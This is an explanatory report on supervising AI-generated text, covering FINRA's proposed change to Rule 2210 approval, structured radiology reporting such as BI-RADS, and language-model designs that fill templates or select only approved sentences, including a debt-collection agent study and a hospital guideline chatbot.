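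In support of the change, FINRA argues that firms find it hard to work out which standard applies to an AI-generated message, because that depends on how widely the message is distributed and whether it is promotional, and that the speed and volume of such messages add to the difficulty. Some firms and others told FINRA that compulsory human sign-off is hard to reconcile with using AI to review messages. FINRA accepts that AI tools can be part of a firm's supervision if the firm vets, tests and monitors them. It acknowledges that the change may reduce oversight of some messages, but expects no material loss of investor protection because the content standards and the firm's responsibility would remain.

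Mannello, an advertising supervisor at the brokerage firm Osaic, supports the change and writes in *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that the current rule often demands equal review for messages with very different risks. The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT), which certifies derivatives professionals, also supports the change but doubts that firms can apply the factor on the preparer's qualifications. ICFDT (2026) argues that a supervisor often can't verify an influencer's claimed expertise, so firms will copy the factor into their procedures and ignore it. ICFDT acknowledges that it would benefit from a rule that gives weight to its credentials. Its prediction is still plausible, because public companies often responded to new disclosure subjects with generic text. ICFDT also asks that firms record who validated an AI system, which would take little effort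 and give an examiner somebody to question.

The proposal would leave firms less certain that they comply. Connors, Leon and colleagues (2026), in *FINRA Seeks to Modernize Rule 2210*, point out that a principal's approval would no longer be enough to satisfy the rule. Compliance would depend on whether a firm's supervisory framework was reasonable, which an examiner might dispute years later. A cautious firm may prefer to keep requiring approval for everything, which the proposal would allow.

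The clearest calls for caution were about related proposals. State securities regulators, commenting through NASAA (2025) on FINRA's wider review of its rules, wanted any changes to be "narrow and targeted" and to put investor protection first. Dropping universal approval would probably be broader than that. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, opposed a separate amendment to Rule 2210 that would let firms show investors projected returns. It considers such projections inherently misleading in most circumstances.

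Comments on the July proposal closed on 11 September 2026. FINRA does not appear to have announced a decision, and any final version needs the SEC's approval, so the existing requirement still applies. The SEC approved the amendment on projections in October. Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, traces the idea for that amendment to a FINRA notice of February 2017, which suggests that the July proposal may not be settled quickly.

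Under the October amendment, firms may give projections only to investors with the resources and financial expertise to evaluate them, and generally not to a mass audience. This creates a new difficulty for chatbots. A principal approving a brochure can check its mailing list, but a chatbot open to all customers has to establish who is asking before it answers, much as the debt collector's voice agent must know who picked up the phone.

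### "Review cannot scale, so approve the system instead"

The argument from speed and volume can go further than FINRA takes it. If nobody can review every message, perhaps firms should approve the system that writes them. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A model writes more messages than principals can read in time.
2. Reading only some of them gives customers little protection.
3. Tests of the system show how good its messages will be.
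4. Approving the system can therefore replace approving its messages.

The volume of AI-generated text makes approval before use impractical in live conversation. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 replies take about 83 hours to read. A dozen reviewers could finish in a day, but customers won't wait that long for an answer. Advertising is different because the firm decides how much to produce. It can have a model write 20 versions of an email instead of 10,000, and a principal can read all 20 before any are sent.

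FINRA's filing data don't establish whether volume has overwhelmed principals. ICFDT cites the 172,898 post-use filings as a sign of how much firms now produce, but they average only about 100 a year per firm in the data, and the median is far lower. The count also leaves out everything that firms don't have to file, which may include most AI-generated text.

Reading a sample of messages protects customers more than the argument implies, and firms already supervise brokers' emails to individual customers this way. A sample will probably reveal a mistake that recurs in every tenth message but miss one that occurs once and costs a customer her savings. Firms therefore have good reason to have a person review the most dangerous kinds of message before they go out. If software picks out those messages, the firm must test that software too. Reading every message also offers less protection than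 it seems to, given how many faults principals missed.

A deeper problem with the claim about tests is that a test estimates an error rate, but the harm also depends on the number of messages. Suppose a firm's brokers answer questions from 2,000 customers a month and mislead 5% of them, or 100 people. The firm then introduces a chatbot that answers 100,000 customers a month and misleads only 1%, or 1,000 people. To mislead no more than 100, the chatbot would need an error rate of 0.1%. By the same calculation as for the hospital's chatbot, the firm would need about 3,000 test answers without an error to be 95% confident of a rate that low. A high volume of messages therefore makes the system harder to approve, as well as making individual review impractical.

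The chatbot also gives 99,000 good answers, many of them to people who would otherwise have had none. That may well justify more errors in total, but somebody has to make that judgement openly, and a percentage pass mark hides it. A model that misreads a withdrawal rule may also mislead everyone who asks about it, whereas brokers tend to misunderstand different things. But the firm can fix the error for everyone by correcting the model once.

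Even if the tests are good, it matters who approves the system. Under FINRA's proposal, a firm would approve its own system, and FINRA could ask for the evidence later. The new brokerage firms also approved their own advertisements, and outside reviewers found faults in 69% of them. The FDA's change control plans for medical devices are stricter than FINRA's proposal, because the agency authorises the plan before the manufacturer relies on it.

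A firm can use testing and sampling without giving up approval before use. A principal can approve the greeting, the standard explanation of fees and anything else that goes to every customer. A person can check recommendations of complex products before they go out, and the firm can use tests and samples for the rest. FINRA could also treat a new chatbot somewhat like a new firm, by requiring the firm to file a sample of its conversations for a year from first use. The sample would miss rare errors, but people whose pay doesn't depend on the chatbot's success would see the common ones early.

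## Clinical reports built from fixed categories and templates

Professional bodies and hospitals decide in advance which fields a radiology report must contain, what its terms mean, or which conclusions the radiologist may choose from. A fully trained radiologist can then usually issue the report without anyone else approving it. "Structured reporting" can refer to any of these three constraints, so a study that finds it works may be evidence for only one of them.

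### Template, vocabulary and category

A *template* sets the fields of a report and their order. A *controlled vocabulary* gives each permitted term a definition. A *category* sums up the case and comes with a recommended next step. In a mammogram report, the template puts breast density before the findings, the vocabulary defines a "circumscribed" mass, and the recommended next step for the category "Suspicious" is a biopsy.

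In *Redefining the structure of structured reporting in radiology*, Nobel, Kok and Robben (2020) distinguish software that helps a radiologist enter text, such as templates and drop-down menus, from agreement about what the text should contain. They argue that the agreement has to come first, because a menu's usefulness depends on the options it contains.

A department can have a template without a shared vocabulary. In *Consistency in knee MRI reporting templates*, a 2026 survey of specialists, 41 of 73 respondents used templates, but the terms in them varied widely. *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* (Horvat, Moraes and colleagues, 2026) describes a Brazilian vocabulary for all types of cancer that matches words for certainty to estimated probabilities. Radiologists can use it to tell oncologists how sure they are, but the terms are not tied to fixed actions,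 and the oncologist decides on treatment.

### BI-RADS, category by category

The American College of Radiology's (ACR) Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) combines all three. The college announced the current edition, v2025, on 1 December 2025, and it is the first major update since 2013, according to Radiology Business' *ACR outlines key changes in the new BI-RADS guidelines* (2025).

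The vocabulary makes fairly fine distinctions. A mass is "circumscribed" if at least 75% of its margin is sharply defined, and "spiculated" if lines radiate from it. Calcium deposits are generally "grouped" if at least five lie within a centimetre of each other. After describing the findings, the radiologist chooses one of the assessment categories below, which come from the ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025).

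| Category | Meaning | Likelihood of cancer | Recommended next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Not given | Take more images, or obtain earlier mammograms for comparison |
| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Another mammogram in six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4 | Suspicious | Above 2%, below 95% | Biopsy |
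| 5 | Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proved by biopsy | Not given | Follow-up with a surgeon or oncologist, and treatment, usually surgery |

Categories 1 and 2 lead to the same next step, but a radiologist uses category 2 when a harmless finding is worth describing, so that the next radiologist doesn't mistake it for something new. Category 4 covers such a wide range of cancer risk that the college divides it into 4A (up to 10%), 4B (up to 50%) and 4C (below 95%). All three lead to a biopsy, but a benign result is expected after 4A, while after 4C it should make the doctor wonder whether the needle missed the tumour.

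The defined terms do not determine the category, so two radiologists can agree that a mass is oval and circumscribed and still choose different categories. According to *How to improve your breast cancer program*, early users found the system confusing partly because the guidelines did not state how to get from a mammogram's features to a final assessment.

The category also does not strictly determine the action. According to *Impact of Imaging Biomarkers and AI on Breast Cancer Management*, the 2013 edition separated the two to give radiologists flexibility in what they recommend. For example, a woman with a painful but harmless cyst may want it drained. "Benign" is the right category for her, even though she needs more than routine screening.

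The college's comparison of the two editions, ACR (2025), lists dozens of revisions. The college dropped "microlobulated" as a description of a mass's margin because people confused it with "lobulated", which describes shape. It replaced "milk of calcium" with "layering", which describes what the radiologist sees instead of what the deposit contains. It also broadened the next step for category 6, which had been surgical removal when appropriate, because some newer treatments may not involve surgery. That last change illustrates how a recommended action tied to a category can go out of date while the category stays correct.

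Changing the vocabulary can also make old and new reports harder to compare. Radiologists should now call a microlobulated margin "indistinct". If software compares a woman's 2024 report with her 2026 report, it might treat the new word as a change in the mass.

### Cancer pathology checklists

When a surgeon removes a tumour, a pathologist examines it under a microscope and reports what it is and how far it has spread. Many pathologists use a checklist, called a synoptic report, with separate entries for details such as the tumour's size, whether cancer cells reach the cut edge of the tissue, and how many lymph nodes contain cancer. A BI-RADS category sets the next step by itself, but an oncologist reading a synoptic report considers all the entries together, along with the patient's health and wishes.

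The main advantage of a template is that it makes omissions visible. A surgeon who sees a blank next to "cut edge" can phone the pathologist, but might not notice that three paragraphs of good prose never mention the cut edge. Software can also process separate entries. The European Society of Radiology's *ESR paper on structured reporting in radiology* (2018) gives the example of automatically calculating a cancer's stage from them.

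*Structured reporting of head and neck ultrasound examinations* (Ernst, Hodeib and colleagues, 2019) cites an international survey which concluded that cancer checklists took pathologists extra time only at first and then saved time. The paper adds that pathologists and radiologists both receive many queries about ambiguous or incomplete reports. A checklist that takes a minute longer to complete could therefore save time overall by preventing some of these queries, although a survey is weaker evidence of this than timed measurements.

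### Structured reports compared with free text

Ernst and colleagues used timings in their comparison of free-text and structured reports. Two doctors with similar experience independently examined each of 43 patients at a German hospital. One filled in the department's usual form by hand, and the other used software that turned menu choices into sentences. Four raters judged the 86 reports. The structured reports covered 94.4% of the expected structures, and the free-text reports covered 45.6%. The gap was small for salivary glands (95.3% against 88.6%) and much larger for major blood vessels (87.5% against 18.2%). Doctors writing freely may have skipped vessels that looked normal.

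The structured reports took 176.5 seconds on average, compared with 107.3 for free text. The researchers call the extra time negligible, but over 30 examinations a day it comes to about 35 minutes. The groups also differed in more than report format, because one wrote by hand and the other used a computer. That probably explains part of the difference in readability, which raters scored at 100% for structured reports and 47.1% for free text.

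Weimer, Künzel and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy of head and neck sonographies*, ran a larger experiment at ultrasound courses. They randomly assigned 128 participants, nearly all trainee doctors, to write reports in free text or with a template. Each participant received two cases with a patient history and stored images. Experts had written a master report for each case, and two specialists scored the 256 reports against these. Completeness averaged 72.4% with the template and 20.5% with free text, while accuracy averaged 77.3% with the template and 12.5% with free text. The study did not measure reporting time.

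The dental results are just as one-sided. *Structured reporting of dental panoramic images in a hospital-based radiology setting* (Schnitzer, Biechele and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists' free-text reports on 50 whole-jaw X-rays, written between 2008 and 2022, with structured reports that a dentist later wrote for the same images. Two other dentists found that at least one key feature was missing from 96% of the free-text reports and 3% of the structured ones. They judged that 29% of the free-text reports and all of the structured ones allowed a decision about what to do next.

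This comparison tests a dentist against radiologists at least as much as it tests one format against another, because dentists read such images routinely and radiologists seldom do. The dentist who wrote the structured reports also developed the questionnaire, and the raters could see which format they were reading. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge these problems. In a second comparison of dental X-ray reports, *Structured reporting enhances diagnostic quality in periapical dental radiographs*, the raters preferred structured reports but judged both formats sufficient for treatment decisions.

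Whether structure saves time seems to depend on the examination:

- *Sleep medicine:* structured reports took 10.2 minutes and free text 16.8, in a comparison of 50 reports (*Structured Reporting in Sleep Medicine*).
- *CT scans of leg arteries:* total writing time did not differ significantly, but supervisors reviewed structured reports faster (*Impact of Structured Reporting of Lower Extremity CT Angiography on Report Quality*).
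- *Bone density scans:* structured reports were faster, and more so for less experienced people (*Structured reporting has the potential to reduce reporting times of dual-energy x-ray* absorptiometry exams).

A bone density scan suits a template because it produces much the same set of measurements every time. Ernst and colleagues point out that complicated cases take longest to report in a template, because the doctor has to fill in more items and then type whatever the menus don't cover.

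### Marking a report against its own template

Many of these studies define a complete report as one that covers the items in a template, or in the guidelines behind the template. Tiryaki Baştuğ (2025), in *Development and Proof-of-Concept Evaluation of a Structured Reporting Template for Emergency Radiology*, does this openly, calculating completeness as

(mandatory sections completed ÷ total mandatory sections) × 100

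The sections are the ones in the new template. The structured reports scored higher on completeness, but diagnostic accuracy was about the same in both formats. The cases were invented, and the template's designer scored the reports. *A Critical Examination of Academic Hospital Practices* similarly scored 200 brain scan reports against a template that none of the radiologists had used, and found that information was often missing.

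This way of scoring can rank the less useful of two reports higher. Suppose a template has 20 items, three of which concern a patient's swollen salivary gland. One doctor gets those three right and leaves the rest blank, which scores 15%. Another gets those three wrong but correctly marks the 17 normal structures as normal, which scores 85%, even though the surgeon would much rather have the first report.

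Weimer and colleagues' accuracy score has a milder version of this problem. It included points for correctly recording normal structures, and the researchers told participants to report anything absent from the images as unremarkable. The template listed those structures, while doctors writing freely had to remember them. The researchers accept that this may favour structured reports, and say their results don't establish that such reports improve diagnosis.

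Normal findings are worth including in a report. *Radiology reporting* (Brady, 2018) describes a 2011 survey in which half of referring doctors thought that if a report didn't mention a feature, the radiologist might not have looked at it. A completeness score therefore measures something useful, but it would be more useful if it gave a tumour more weight than a normal structure.

*Structured reporting in radiology* (Nobel, van Geel and Robben, 2021) reviewed 63 studies and gave its highest grade for evidence to only one, a trial that Johnson and colleagues published in 2009, with a second paper in 2010. The trial compared brain scan reports that trainee radiologists dictated with reports they built by clicking on options, all for patients with a possible stroke. Only the method of reporting differed. The clicking system did not make the reports more accurate or more complete, and the doctors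 who received them did not find them clearer.

In many of the other studies, experts met or searched the literature to list what a good report should contain, then built that list into the template. These studies therefore tested the list and the software together, and the same experts sometimes scored the results. I think most of the benefit probably comes from agreeing on the list, but one trial of one system for one type of scan isn't enough to confirm it.

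Two smaller studies in the review are consistent with that reading. Trainees using a checklist for neck CT scans missed just as many fractures, but fewer other abnormalities. A checklist for facial injuries did not improve trainees' accuracy. A checklist can remind a doctor to look somewhere, but it won't help much if the doctor is already looking for a fracture and fails to see it.

The evidence on readers is also mixed. Brady describes a 2005 experiment in which 16 medical students strongly preferred structured reports but read them no faster and understood them no better. In a 2017 survey of almost 150 clinicians, readers missed critical findings in 34.9% of unstructured reports and 17.3% of structured ones. However, the unstructured reports covered abdominal and blood vessel scans, while the structured ones covered brain and chest scans, so the difference could come from the type of scan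 as much as from the format.

In *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining of the report proofreading process*, Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020) tracked every word changed between the draft and final versions of 78,625 reports at a Swiss hospital. The findings section needed far fewer corrections in structured reports than in prose reports. The impression section, where the radiologist states a conclusion, showed no such difference. Structure seems to help radiologists record what they see more than it helps them interpret it.

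### When the form does not fit

Some findings don't fit any field in a report template. *Structured reporting: a fusion reactor hungry for fuel* cites a comparison in which the Radiological Society of North America's templates covered only 17–49% of the concepts in ordinary radiology reports. A free-text box solves this for a human reader, but software that reads only the fixed fields will miss what the radiologist typed there. In *Implementation of structured reporting in clinical routine*, radiologists and referring doctors at a hospital with seven years' experience of structured reports still thought that some unstructured content would always be necessary.

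The FDA requires radiologists to describe breast density with one of four sentences, such as "The breasts are almost entirely fatty." The plural doesn't fit a woman who has had one breast removed, so the FDA had to approve an alternative standard that permits "The breast is almost entirely fatty." It did so in July 2025, according to Applied Radiology's *FDA Breast Density Reporting is in Effect. Ready for Patient Conversations?*, ten months after it began enforcing the original sentences.

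Templates prefilled with normal findings create a different danger. An abdominal template might contain the line "Gallbladder: normal" by default. If the patient's gallbladder was removed years ago, leaving that line in is an embarrassing error. If the line is "Adrenal glands: normal" and there is a small tumour, nobody may look again for years. Readers of the finished report can't tell whether the radiologist examined the gland or just left the line unchanged. Nobel and colleagues' review includes a 2012 study in which prefilled templates alone changed neither the error rate nor dictation time. The error result is some reassurance, but the lack of time saved is a reason to ask what the prefilled text is for. A hospital could leave each field blank until the radiologist chooses an entry, though this would require more clicking.

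Radiologists put some cases in intermediate categories where they don't belong. *BI-RADS 3* calls "probably benign" perhaps the hardest category to use properly, and reports considerable disagreement among readers. The definition allows a cancer risk of up to 2%. In large follow-up studies cited by *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the rate was about 0.2% at six months and 0.39% at two years, similar to the rate among women in categories 1 and 2. The standard advice would bring all the women in the "probably benign" category back after six months. Another study found a rate of 1.86% over two years among women recalled from screening, so the extent of the overuse varies considerably.

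All of these rates fit the definition, because the category's only lower limit is zero. A radiologist who hesitates between "benign" and "probably benign" can always choose the second. A missed cancer may lead to a lawsuit, while an unnecessary mammogram rarely does. Company lawyers have much the same reason to keep an extra risk factor in an annual report.

Biopsies in category 4A are a weaker example. At one centre, 1,083 of 2,433 biopsied cases were 4A, and about 8.8% of those were cancer. That rate is within the 2% to 10% risk that defines 4A, so the radiologists were using the category correctly. If too many of these biopsies find no cancer, the remedy is a higher threshold rather than better compliance.

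A radiologist can also select a category that contradicts the written description, such as "Benign" for a spiculated mass. Software can flag such combinations, but it must allow legitimate exceptions, like the case of the woman with the painful cyst.

Careful people can miss contradictions in a structured report. Horvat and colleagues asked their expert panel to compare two reports on the same patient, and more than 88% thought the structured one was better for guiding clinical decisions. That report's comparison field names an MRI scan from August 2022, but its conclusion describes changes since a CT scan from December 2022. Although every heading is in the right place, the oncologist can't be sure which scan "unchanged" refers to.

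### The mammogram law and the density letter

US law enforces the mammography categories through annual inspections. Since 10 September 2024, inspectors have also checked for the density category and the new letter to patients, according to the FDA's *Important Information*. A facility must send out a "Suspicious" or "Highly Suggestive of Malignancy" result within seven days of interpreting the mammogram. A facility that marks a report incomplete because it needs earlier mammograms must issue a final assessment within 30 days, whether or not those mammograms arrive, so a radiologist can't use "incomplete" to postpone a decision indefinitely.

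The law relies on an annual audit of outcomes to check whether radiologists choose the right categories. Each facility must calculate how many women each radiologist recalled, how many cancers they found, and how often their positive results turned out to be cancer. A radiologist who sends too many healthy women for biopsy will score low on the last measure. None of the three measures directly counts how often a radiologist uses category 3.

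The patient's letter contains one of two prescribed statements about breast density. Both explain that dense tissue makes cancer harder to see on a mammogram and raises the risk of developing it, and both advise the woman to talk to her healthcare provider. One version says that her tissue is not dense, while the other says that it is and that further imaging tests may help find cancers in some people. The radiologist chooses among four density categories, two of which count as dense, but the letter tells the woman only whether her tissue is dense.

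Research on other density notices suggests that women take in only some of this information. *Factors Associated with Increased Knowledge about Breast Density in South Australian Women* cites a study of women screened in Western Australia, where the service already sent density notices. Among women who had received one, 85% knew that density makes mammograms less sensitive, compared with 54% of other women. Only 25% knew that density raises the risk of cancer, compared with 13.2% of other women. The study did not assign the notices at random, so the notices may not fully explain these differences.

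The Western Australian letter had a reading level of grade 12.2, above the usually recommended grade 8, according to *Australian Women’s Intentions and Psychological Outcomes Related to Breast Density Notification*, which used an adapted version in a trial. In the United States, many state laws required notices before the federal rule. *Sociodemographic Variations in Women’s Reports of Discussions With Clinicians About Breast Density* reports that fewer than half of women discuss density with a clinician, although most notices recommend it. *Breast cancer worry, uncertainty, and perceived risk following breast density notification* studied a mostly Hispanic group of women and found that those whose main language was Spanish temporarily became more uncertain about their risk and screening options after learning about density.

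These results don't come from tests of the FDA's own sentences, which are shorter and plainer than many official letters. But they are a good reason to test wording on patients before making it compulsory. If a clinic notices patients misreading a prescribed sentence, it can explain the sentence but can't change it.

### When a language model fills in the form

A radiologist could avoid the clicking by dictating as usual and letting a language model put the content into the template. Software can then check that every required field has an entry and that every entry is on the permitted list, but this doesn't ensure that the entries match the dictation. If the radiologist says, "There is a spiculated mass in the right breast," and the model enters "left", the report still passes because the field accepts either "left" or "right".

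| Error | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid category | Assessment: "Probably fine" | A format check |
| Contradictory fields | A spiculated mass with the category "Benign" | A rule that compares fields, with exceptions |
| Wrong side | "Right breast" becomes "left" | Comparing the form with the dictation |
| Lost negation | "No enlarged lymph nodes" becomes "Lymph nodes: abnormal" | Comparing the form with the dictation |
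| Invented normal finding | The radiologist never mentions the skin, and the form says "Skin: normal" | Comparing the form with the dictation |
| Missed finding | The radiologist overlooks a mass | Looking at the images again |

A strict format can cause a model to invent normal findings. If the model must fill every field and the only options are "normal" and "abnormal", it has to guess about anything the radiologist left out. A third option, "not mentioned", would let the model leave the question to the radiologist.

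Researchers have measured error rates for a similar task, in which models rewrite radiology reports in plain language for patients. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a 2026 meta-analysis, estimates that 7.2% of rewritten reports contain at least one error, based on 13 studies, and that 0.9% contain a clinically significant error, based on only two. A model that fills in a template has less freedom to add explanations, but it has to choose one option where a paraphrase could stay vague, so its error rate might be higher or lower.

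In *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (2026), a model wrote reports directly from chest X-rays, and a radiologist reviewed 100 of them. The model often reused stock sentences, was unreliable on small abnormalities, and sometimes put a finding on the wrong side. The study also identified reversed negation as a dangerous error. Writing a report from an image is harder than rearranging a dictation, and one reviewer's opinion can't establish how common the errors are.

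People make the same mistakes. In the Swiss hospital's drafts, the four words changed most often were "right", "left", "one" and "none". Speech recognition also introduces errors. Brady cites a review of one department's reports from a single day, which found errors in 90 of 378, including nine that the reviewers considered very significant. Speech recognition has improved since then, but a model that copies a dictation faithfully will also copy any errors in it.

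A second model could look for some of these errors. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, an October 2026 study of such checking, sorts errors into five types, including contradictions between the findings and the conclusion, and confusion of left and right. A reader could identify all five from the report alone. They do not include a radiologist's failure to mention a tumour, because checking the text cannot reveal that omission.

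A vendor's accuracy figure may refer to individual fields rather than whole reports. If a model fills each field correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every field right in a 30-field report about 74% of the time (0.99<sup>30</sup>). Roughly one report in four will therefore contain a mistake. Many of these mistakes will be trivial, but the radiologist can't know which ones are trivial without checking.

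Checking all 30 fields against the dictation might take longer than filling them in. A hospital could instead ask the radiologist to confirm only a few entries, such as the side, the size of any mass and the final category, with the dictated words displayed next to each. A system limited to approved sentences would need the same check, because it could still choose an approved sentence that names the wrong side.

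## Models that can only select approved sentences

A selection system, such as the debt-collection agent described earlier, uses only approved text. Its model reads what a person typed or said and outputs only the number of a sentence in the catalogue. The model can choose the wrong sentence, and sometimes the catalogue has no suitable one.

### From question to sentence

A borrower on the phone to a lender's automated agent has confirmed her name and asks, "So how much do I still owe you people?" The agent answers in four steps:

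1. *Interpret the question.* The model receives the transcript so far, its instructions and the catalogue, and identifies this as a question about her balance.
2. *Choose an entry.* It outputs an identifier, such as 31.
3. *Fill the blanks.* Entry 31 is "Your outstanding balance is {amount} baht, due on {date}." Ordinary software takes the amount and the date from the lender's records.
4. *Send the sentence.* The software passes the finished text to a speech synthesiser.

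The software fills in the amount, so the model can't misquote it. But the software can still take the amount from the wrong record, perhaps her husband's if the couple share a phone number. The reviewer who approved entry 31 saw only a blank where the amount goes. A careful reviewer therefore also approves the rule for filling the blank, including what happens when the record is empty.

### Keeping the model on the list

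A language model can output any text, including an identifier that isn't in the catalogue, such as 310, or a sentence of its own. The simplest safeguard is for the software to look up each output in the catalogue and, if it finds no match, ask the model again or send a standard fallback. A bad identifier then causes a short delay, but the customer sees no unapproved words.

Another method, constrained decoding, restricts the model while it generates. Before the model picks each token, the software sets the probability of every token that can't lead to a valid identifier to zero, and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. If *V* is the set of tokens still allowed and *p*(*t*) is the model's original probability for token *t*, the new probability of each allowed token is

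*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ<sub>*v* ∈ *V*</sub> *p*(*v*)

With the identifiers 23, 31 and 40, for example, a model that has already written "3" can only continue with "1".

The rescaling can hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose each identifier is a single token, and the model gives 6% to entry 31, 4% to entry 40, and 90% to words that would begin "I'm not sure what you mean". After rescaling, entry 31 has 60%, and the caller hears it as a confident answer. The catalogue therefore needs one entry for asking the caller to rephrase and another for transferring the call to a person. Software can also transfer the call when every valid identifier had a low probability before rescaling.

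The Thai debt-collection agent built by Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues responds by calling a tool named "reply", whose definition lists the valid sentence identifiers. The researchers renumbered and shuffled the catalogue for every training conversation. If the balance sentence had always been number 31, the model could have memorised that number without learning to read the catalogue.

### Selecting, copying and rewriting

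Two other designs can look like selection to the person using them. In verbatim extraction, the model picks lines from an approved document and software copies them unchanged. In retrieval followed by free writing, software finds relevant passages and the model writes its own answer from them. A patient who asks whether she can crush her Velotensin tablet, the invented blood pressure drug, might get these answers:

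| Design | Model's output | What the patient reads |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Entry 88 | "Do not crush Velotensin. If you can't swallow the tablet, call the pharmacy." |
| Verbatim extraction | Line 12 of the leaflet | "Take one tablet by mouth once a day." |
| Retrieval, then free writing | A new sentence | "Take one tablet a day. Mixing it into yoghurt can make it easier to swallow." |

Entry 88 was written to answer this question. The leaflet doesn't cover crushing, so the copied line is accurate but unhelpful. The free-writing model retrieved the same line and added dangerous advice.

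Extraction doesn't require anyone to write a catalogue, so a hospital with hundreds of guidelines can use them as they are. But the guidelines were written for people who read whole pages, and a line can lose its meaning when software copies it alone. For example, "Give 40 mg" is unsafe without its heading, "Adults with normal kidney function".

### The debt-collection agent

Each creditor writes its own calling procedure based on the law and revises the procedure from time to time. In their October 2026 study, Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues asked whether one small model could learn to follow procedures it was not trained on.

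A typical procedure in the study has a catalogue of 57 entries, seven tools, and 15 states, which are points in the call such as checking identity or disclosing the debt. For each state, the procedure lists the sentences the agent may use, the tools it must call, and the state that follows each thing the caller might do. All of this is in one machine-readable document, which software uses to write the model's instructions, generate training conversations, mark the tests, and limit the model's tools. For example, the model can look up the account only after the caller confirms her name.

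The researchers began with eight basic procedures, four for debt collection and four for other calls, such as appointment reminders. They varied the tool names, the wording and the limits on payment requests to generate 340 procedures in eight families. They withheld one entire family and trained a model on 2,506 generated conversations from 297 procedures in the other seven. The model has 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

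| Test calls | Number | Passed before training | Passed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen procedures from families used in training | 22 | 7 | 22 |
| Procedure from the withheld family | 21 | 8 | 18 |
| All | 43 | 15 | 40 |

After training, the model still passed every call it had passed before. Even before training, it followed the conversation well, passing at least 97% of the checks that depended on what the caller had said. But it passed only about 70% of those that depended on the procedure, such as whether it recorded the right outcome at the end of the call.

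In each of the three calls that the trained model failed, it covered everything it had to say and chose no sentence that the procedure ruled out, but it failed to record the correct outcome. With this kind of error, a borrower who has just agreed to pay could get another demand the next day. A catalogue of approved sentences doesn't prevent such errors because it controls only what the model says.

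The researchers also tested a model with 27 billion parameters and no special training, which passed 37 of the 43 calls. That is close enough to 40 that the order might change in a larger test. On the 21-call set, a single model passed eight calls in one run and nine in another, even at temperature zero. Training was worthwhile here because creditors want to keep their call data on their own premises, and the study's machine has one 40 GB processor, which can't hold the larger model at 16-bit precision. A lender with better hardware should probably try a larger model before paying to train a small one.

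The simulated callers followed fixed scripts that included only events the procedure covered. The model also read text, so it never dealt with misheard words. Real borrowers cry, argue, pass the phone to a relative and raise matters that nobody planned for, so the pass rate on real calls would probably be lower.

### When the procedure is wrong

Software can check only some of a procedure's constraints. In the 57-entry procedure, it can check 8 of the 35. The other 27 are ordinary sentences in the model's instructions, and nothing verifies that the model obeys them. The trained model passed all 222 constraint checks, but these covered only the constraints that software can check, and the untrained model had passed 220.

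Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues also audited the procedures and the material generated from them and found 11 defects. In the most serious, which affected about 1% of the generated conversations, the agent told a caller the balance without first verifying the caller's identity. Thai law forbids this disclosure even when the wording is approved.

The automatic tests exposed that defect and seven others but missed three, because the answer key came from the same document that contained the mistake. In three procedures, for instance, a caller's silence led to an outcome that counted as success, so a model that recorded a silent call as a success got full marks. In 441 of 970 recorded calls, another undetected defect put the software's internal text into a field meant for customers.

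A creditor could catch more of these mistakes by having a lawyer who hasn't seen the procedure write some of the tests from the statute. Without such tests, a high score shows only that the agent follows one company's reading of the law. The score also doesn't cover rules outside the agent's control, such as the permitted hours for calling.

### Copying lines from hospital guidelines

Doctors at University College London Hospitals look up local guidelines on the intranet, and several told researchers that this was slow or difficult. In *Clean & Clear*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that answers questions by quoting the guidelines verbatim. A small open-weight model first picks the question's topic from a list, then outputs the numbers of the lines that answer it, and software copies those lines to the screen.

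The researchers used six guidelines, with an average of 47 lines each, and scored the chatbot in two ways:

- *Recall* = relevant lines copied ÷ all relevant lines
- *Precision* = relevant lines copied ÷ all lines copied

Average recall was 1.00, so the chatbot missed no line that the researchers had marked as relevant. Average precision was 0.43, so more than half of what it copied was unnecessary. Precision ranged from 0.85 for pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, down to 0.10 for a hot, swollen joint, where a doctor who needs three lines has to read 30.

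Perfect recall is less impressive when precision is this low, since a chatbot that copied the entire guideline would also have a recall of 1.00. For this measurement, the researchers also ran each question five times and combined the answers. Combining runs can only add lines, so it raises recall and tends to lower precision.

Seven doctors then tried the chatbot, which this time ran each question only once because the hospital's connection was poor. They gave 39 ratings on set questions and reported one major omission. They then asked their own questions about invented patients and gave 16 ratings, reporting another major omission and one irrelevant answer. They rated 85% of the answers to set questions "very relevant", but only 44% of the answers to their own. With only two major omissions in 55 ratings, the true rate could be below 1% or above 10%. But these omissions show that a design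 that never invents text can still leave out something important.

Ive and colleagues found no text from outside the guideline in any answer, as the design intends, but the design doesn't ensure that the model selects the right line. In their published sample prompt, the task is to find the definition of a hypertensive emergency, in which very high blood pressure is damaging an organ. Line 0 has that definition, but the sample answer is line 1, which defines hypertensive *urgency*, where there is no such damage. The researchers paraphrased their examples for publication, so this may be an error in the write-up. It still illustrates the danger, because a doctor would see genuine hospital text with nothing to suggest that it belongs to a different condition.

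The text itself can also be wrong. The researchers converted the guidelines from PDF files with character-recognition software and corrected the errors by hand. If they had overlooked a missing decimal point in a dose, the chatbot would have copied the wrong dose.

The doctors wanted to know why the chatbot had chosen particular lines, so the researchers tried a related model that writes out its reasoning. Two doctors rated 18 of its explanations and considered 13 very good, four slightly flawed and one seriously flawed. But an explanation is new text that nobody has approved, so displaying it gives up the main advantage of copying. The hospital could instead highlight the chosen lines within the full guideline, so that the doctor also sees the heading above them and the exceptions below.

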